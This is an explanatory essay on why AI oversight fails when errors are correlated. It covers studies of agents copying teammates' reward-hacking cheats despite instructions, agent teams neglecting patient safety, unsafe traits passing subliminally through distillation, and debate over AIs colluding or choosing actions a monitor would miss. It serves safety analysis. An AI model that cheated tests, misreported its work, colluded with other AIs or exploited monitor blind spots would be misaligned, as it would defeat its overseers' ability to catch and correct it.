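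Fixed options also make wrong answers more likely to match. Two models that misread a legal question have only three wrong options to choose from, but if they wrote essays instead, their errors could be very different. The tests are therefore a poor guide to open-ended work. They are a better guide to monitoring, where a reviewer must either allow or block an action, so two reviewers who wrongly allow it make the same error.

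Studies of more realistic tasks also find high correlations between models' errors, but the way error is measured can inflate the figures. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well applicants' CVs suited various jobs, and defined a model's error as its rating minus a person's. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. However, subtracting the same person's rating from both models' ratings makes the errors correlate even if the ratings are unrelated. If all three sets of ratings were random and varied equally, the errors would still have a correlation of 0.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If that study measured error as forecast minus outcome, it has the same problem, because a surprising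 event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once.

In a simulation based on the CV ratings, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the difference is not all due to error, but it shows how little a second opinion from another model may change a decision.

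None of these tests measures whether two models share a bad goal. If a model acquired such a goal through an accident of its own training, another company's model would have no particular reason to help it pursue that goal. A monitor from a different developer could then be a much better safeguard than the correlations on exam questions suggest. But if the goal came from a training method that many developers use, their models might share it too.

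## When AI agents influence each other

The two inertial units on Flight 501 had no effect on each other, and each would have stopped when it did even if the other had not been on board. AI agents that work together can also fail together because one agent reads what another has written and changes its behaviour as a result. Two agents may also pursue the same goal, which gives the one that should block a harmful action a reason to let it through.

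The formulas for correlated errors do not cover these cases. Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that two programs fail independently on any given input, which is no longer true once one agent can see the other's work. A correlation measured while two models answered separately cannot be relied on either, because interacting can change how often each model errs.

A shared or hostile purpose breaks a different assumption in Eckhardt and Lee's model, which averages over inputs according to how often each occurs in use. Suppose a monitor misses 1 harmful action in 100. If the agent it watches does harm only by mistake, about 1 per cent of the harmful actions get through. But an agent that intends harm, and can tell which actions the monitor would miss, will choose only those, and nearly all of them will get through.

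### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Agents were told not to write code to suit the tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted or rejected each submission.

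The agents in the first 14 experiments were all copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The last three experiments repeated the main tests on other models, but Vaid does not describe any team that mixed models.

In live teams, 94 per cent of the agents who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the problems on which a teammate has already cheated are likely to be the most tempting ones. A later experiment avoided this by planting a set number of accepted cheats in the record:

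| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

If two gpt-4.1 agents worked apart and cheated independently, both would cheat about 0.8 per cent of the time. If the second agent could see the first agent's accepted cheat, both would cheat about 7.7 per cent of the time (0.09 × 0.86), almost ten times as often.

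The acceptance seems to have worked as permission to cheat. When agents working alone were given one sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The record also supplied a method, since it showed code that passed when every honest solution had failed. Peer pressure is harder to detect, since in one test agents cheated no more often when the cheat came from an accepted teammate than when it appeared as an anonymous snippet.

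Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, a copy of gpt-5.6-luna reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work from the record would help.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of whom could read the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the networks did not mark any work as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but it reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In smaller teams, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat had no label.

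Starting again with a fresh agent removed most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat. Agents who had seen one and continued in the same conversation cheated on a second problem 70 per cent of the time, even though the new record was empty. A fresh agent who received only the first agent's notes cheated 39 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when there had been no earlier cheat.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so one agent running on that model might have interrupted the spread. Other models from the same developer may not be immune. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

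### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

Agents can also weaken a safeguard by each leaving it to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The study repeated this comparison with five Claude models.

One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

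The teams gave up more safety than the single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. Neither a model's ability nor its result on one task predicted how a team of its copies would do on another.

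Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix any harm they noticed. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. The model that labelled these behaviours had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels. The explanation also fitted the news task less well.

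Having the copies review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team.

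The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about people in a 2004 paper on protecting nuclear sites. Extra guards can make a site less secure, partly because each guard relies on the others to stay alert. Suppose one guard misses 10 per cent of intruders. Two such guards who fail independently would miss 1 per cent. But if each relaxes and misses 40 per cent, together they miss 16 per cent, which is worse than having one guard. The second guard helps only if each misses fewer than about 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.1.

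Sagan's guards still fail independently. The mistake is to assume that a guard will be as alert in a pair as alone. Srinivasan and colleagues' agents did less for a different reason. They kept to their assigned tasks, as developers often want, and no agent had been assigned to check the whole. That may be why assigning this check to one agent helped.

### Traits that pass between related models

Agents that share a record affect each other while they run. Models can also affect each other through training, because developers often train one model on text written by another. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can pass on traits the text does not appear to contain. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard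 any output that contains anything other than numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student often comes to prefer owls too.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect, called subliminal learning, requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. They explained this mathematically. If both start with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

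Later tests gave conflicting results on how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights. It occurred only with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, and it was weak if the addition was too small or too large. Feng and colleagues disputed this. When they adjusted the learning rate for each size of addition, the smallest passed on the trait most strongly. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with the smallest addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights were all trained. Training all the weights could also pass on the trait, but needed far more data.

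Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found the effect with full training in a small model, so LoRA alone does not explain it. They then tested whether the effect requires a shared base. They scored each student by the probability that it would name the teacher's favourite animal, and used students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher as controls.

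| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base, but it is much weaker. The table overstates the effect for unrelated pairs, because the medians leave out the students that failed to beat the controls. Two other studies found no transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested skill at counting letters. After training on answers to unrelated questions, a student with the teacher's base improved by about 17 percentage points, while a student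 with another base did not improve.

More serious traits than a fondness for owls can pass in the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teacher models to give harmful answers, then used them to train student models from the same base model on harmless questions. The students became more likely to give harmful answers to other questions, even when the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for agents, in which a student picked up its teacher's preference for an unsafe action from records that contained only safe actions.

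Suppose a developer trains a smaller model on an agent's outputs and uses it to monitor that agent. The two models would have different weights, but if they came from the same base model, the monitor could still acquire the agent's bad tendencies from data that looked clean. Building the monitor on a different base model would make this much less likely. Testing the monitor for bad tendencies would also help, but Nief and colleagues show that a test can miss them. One of their student models mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers when given the same background instructions as in training, and in 1 per cent when given different ones.

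### The dispute over using AIs to check AIs

Wentworth's essay *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) compares using one AI to control another with asking Godzilla to defend Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. Wentworth argues that people need an AI overseer only where they cannot spot the problems themselves, so they will not notice if the overseer fails. He also argues that such a plan works only if nothing unexpected happens, and that something unexpected always happens.

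Several commenters objected that engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts all the time. Data centres keep working although their disks constantly fail, and simple watchdog circuits restart computers that freeze. One commenter calculated that if an AI does something dangerous on, say, 1 task in 100, and an overseer misses 1 dangerous action in 10, only 1 task in 1,000 ends badly. Another pointed out that the overseer can be given no power except to switch the other AI off, so that its failure leaves people no worse off than if they had never had it. That commenter conceded that people might become more reckless because they trusted the overseer, and that repeated shutdowns followed by retraining might teach the other AI to avoid detection.

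The best reply in the thread was that engineers rely on failures being mostly random and independent. A checksum, a number calculated from data to detect errors, will catch accidental damage but not someone who changes the data and recalculates the checksum. An AI with bad goals would be more like that person than like a failing disk, so its designers should think about security rather than reliability.

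Wentworth added that overseers could fail together even without deception, because a new AI might reason in a way that none of them had learned to recognise. Error correction in computers also rests on a mathematical theory that has no equivalent for AI. But Wentworth was objecting mainly to plans that rely on AI oversight as the primary protection, and thought that using AIs as research assistants to people was much less fragile.

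The commenter's multiplication is correct if the second figure is the overseer's miss rate on the dangerous actions the AI actually takes. The disagreement is over how large that figure is and whether anyone can measure it. Developers can estimate it for accidents by testing, but a low miss rate on accidents is weak evidence about an AI that chooses its actions to get past the overseer.

Another commenter questioned the comparison to adding a second monster, arguing that people who use AIs to check one another are choosing between two copies of one AI and two different AIs with the same total strength. With two different AIs, the commenter said, people can support whichever behaves better. Wentworth replied that people would be too weak to affect the outcome. That may be true of AIs far more capable than people, but it is a poor reason to prefer copies today.

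The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and later essays that AIs will not collude automatically, and that developers can make collusion difficult by using varied systems with narrow roles, limited memory and few chances to communicate. A secret plan fails if any system that knows about it reveals it. If ten systems each had a 90 per cent chance of joining the plan and decided independently, all ten would join only about 35 per cent of the time. Ten copies that always made the same decision would all join 90 per cent of the time.

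Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that such schemes stop working once the systems are capable enough. The systems could then coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, and people could not take part in the agreement. Limiting communication would not prevent this, because the systems would not need to exchange messages. Differences between them might not prevent it either, if they would all gain by working together against their overseers. Drexler answers that Yudkowsky assumes systems with broad, lasting goals, and that a system built for a bounded task may have no reason to join such an agreement.

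Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for copies, which could coordinate without exceptional ability because each could predict what the other would do by considering what it would do itself. Drexler's argument is more persuasive for systems that really differ, but it depends on how much developers can make them differ. Coordination among agents is already a practical concern. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated and acted together during a test in July.

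Drexler's argument also holds only if someone listens to the system that reveals the plan. In one of Vaid's experiments, a note from an honest agent in the shared record made almost no difference, with 78 of 84 agents copying the accepted cheat, compared with 81 without the note. In another, where the cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat cut the number of agents copying it from 54 to 18. An honest agent is a better safeguard if it can report directly to someone with the authority to stop the others.

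### Whether different techniques fail in the same conditions

Developers can also combine different techniques for making an AI safe in the first place, hoping that one will work where another fails. As with backup units, this gives little protection if all the techniques fail in the same conditions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) assessed seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. These conditions include collusion between AIs and dangerous generalisation, in which an AI behaves well in training but badly in new situations.

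| Technique | How it works | Could collusion defeat it? | Could dangerous generalisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate an AI's outputs, and training favours the better ones | No | Yes |
| AI feedback | Another AI gives the ratings | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Yes | Yes |
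| Iterated amplification | A person divides tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Developers build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals | Unclear | No |

All four techniques that clearly depend on several AIs are open to collusion. The three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) share four weaknesses besides dangerous generalisation. For example, all three may fail if judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. Using them together therefore gives much less protection than three independent safeguards would.

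Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because only one of the seven conditions, dangerous generalisation, clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

These are Dung and Mai's judgments about what might go wrong, and they call their analysis exploratory. Two techniques that share a weakness will not necessarily fail together. Collusion might be likely in a debate between two copies of one model and unlikely in one between very different models, but Dung and Mai count both as the same weakness. They also left out monitoring of finished systems, which they consider a promising addition because it works so differently from the techniques they compared.
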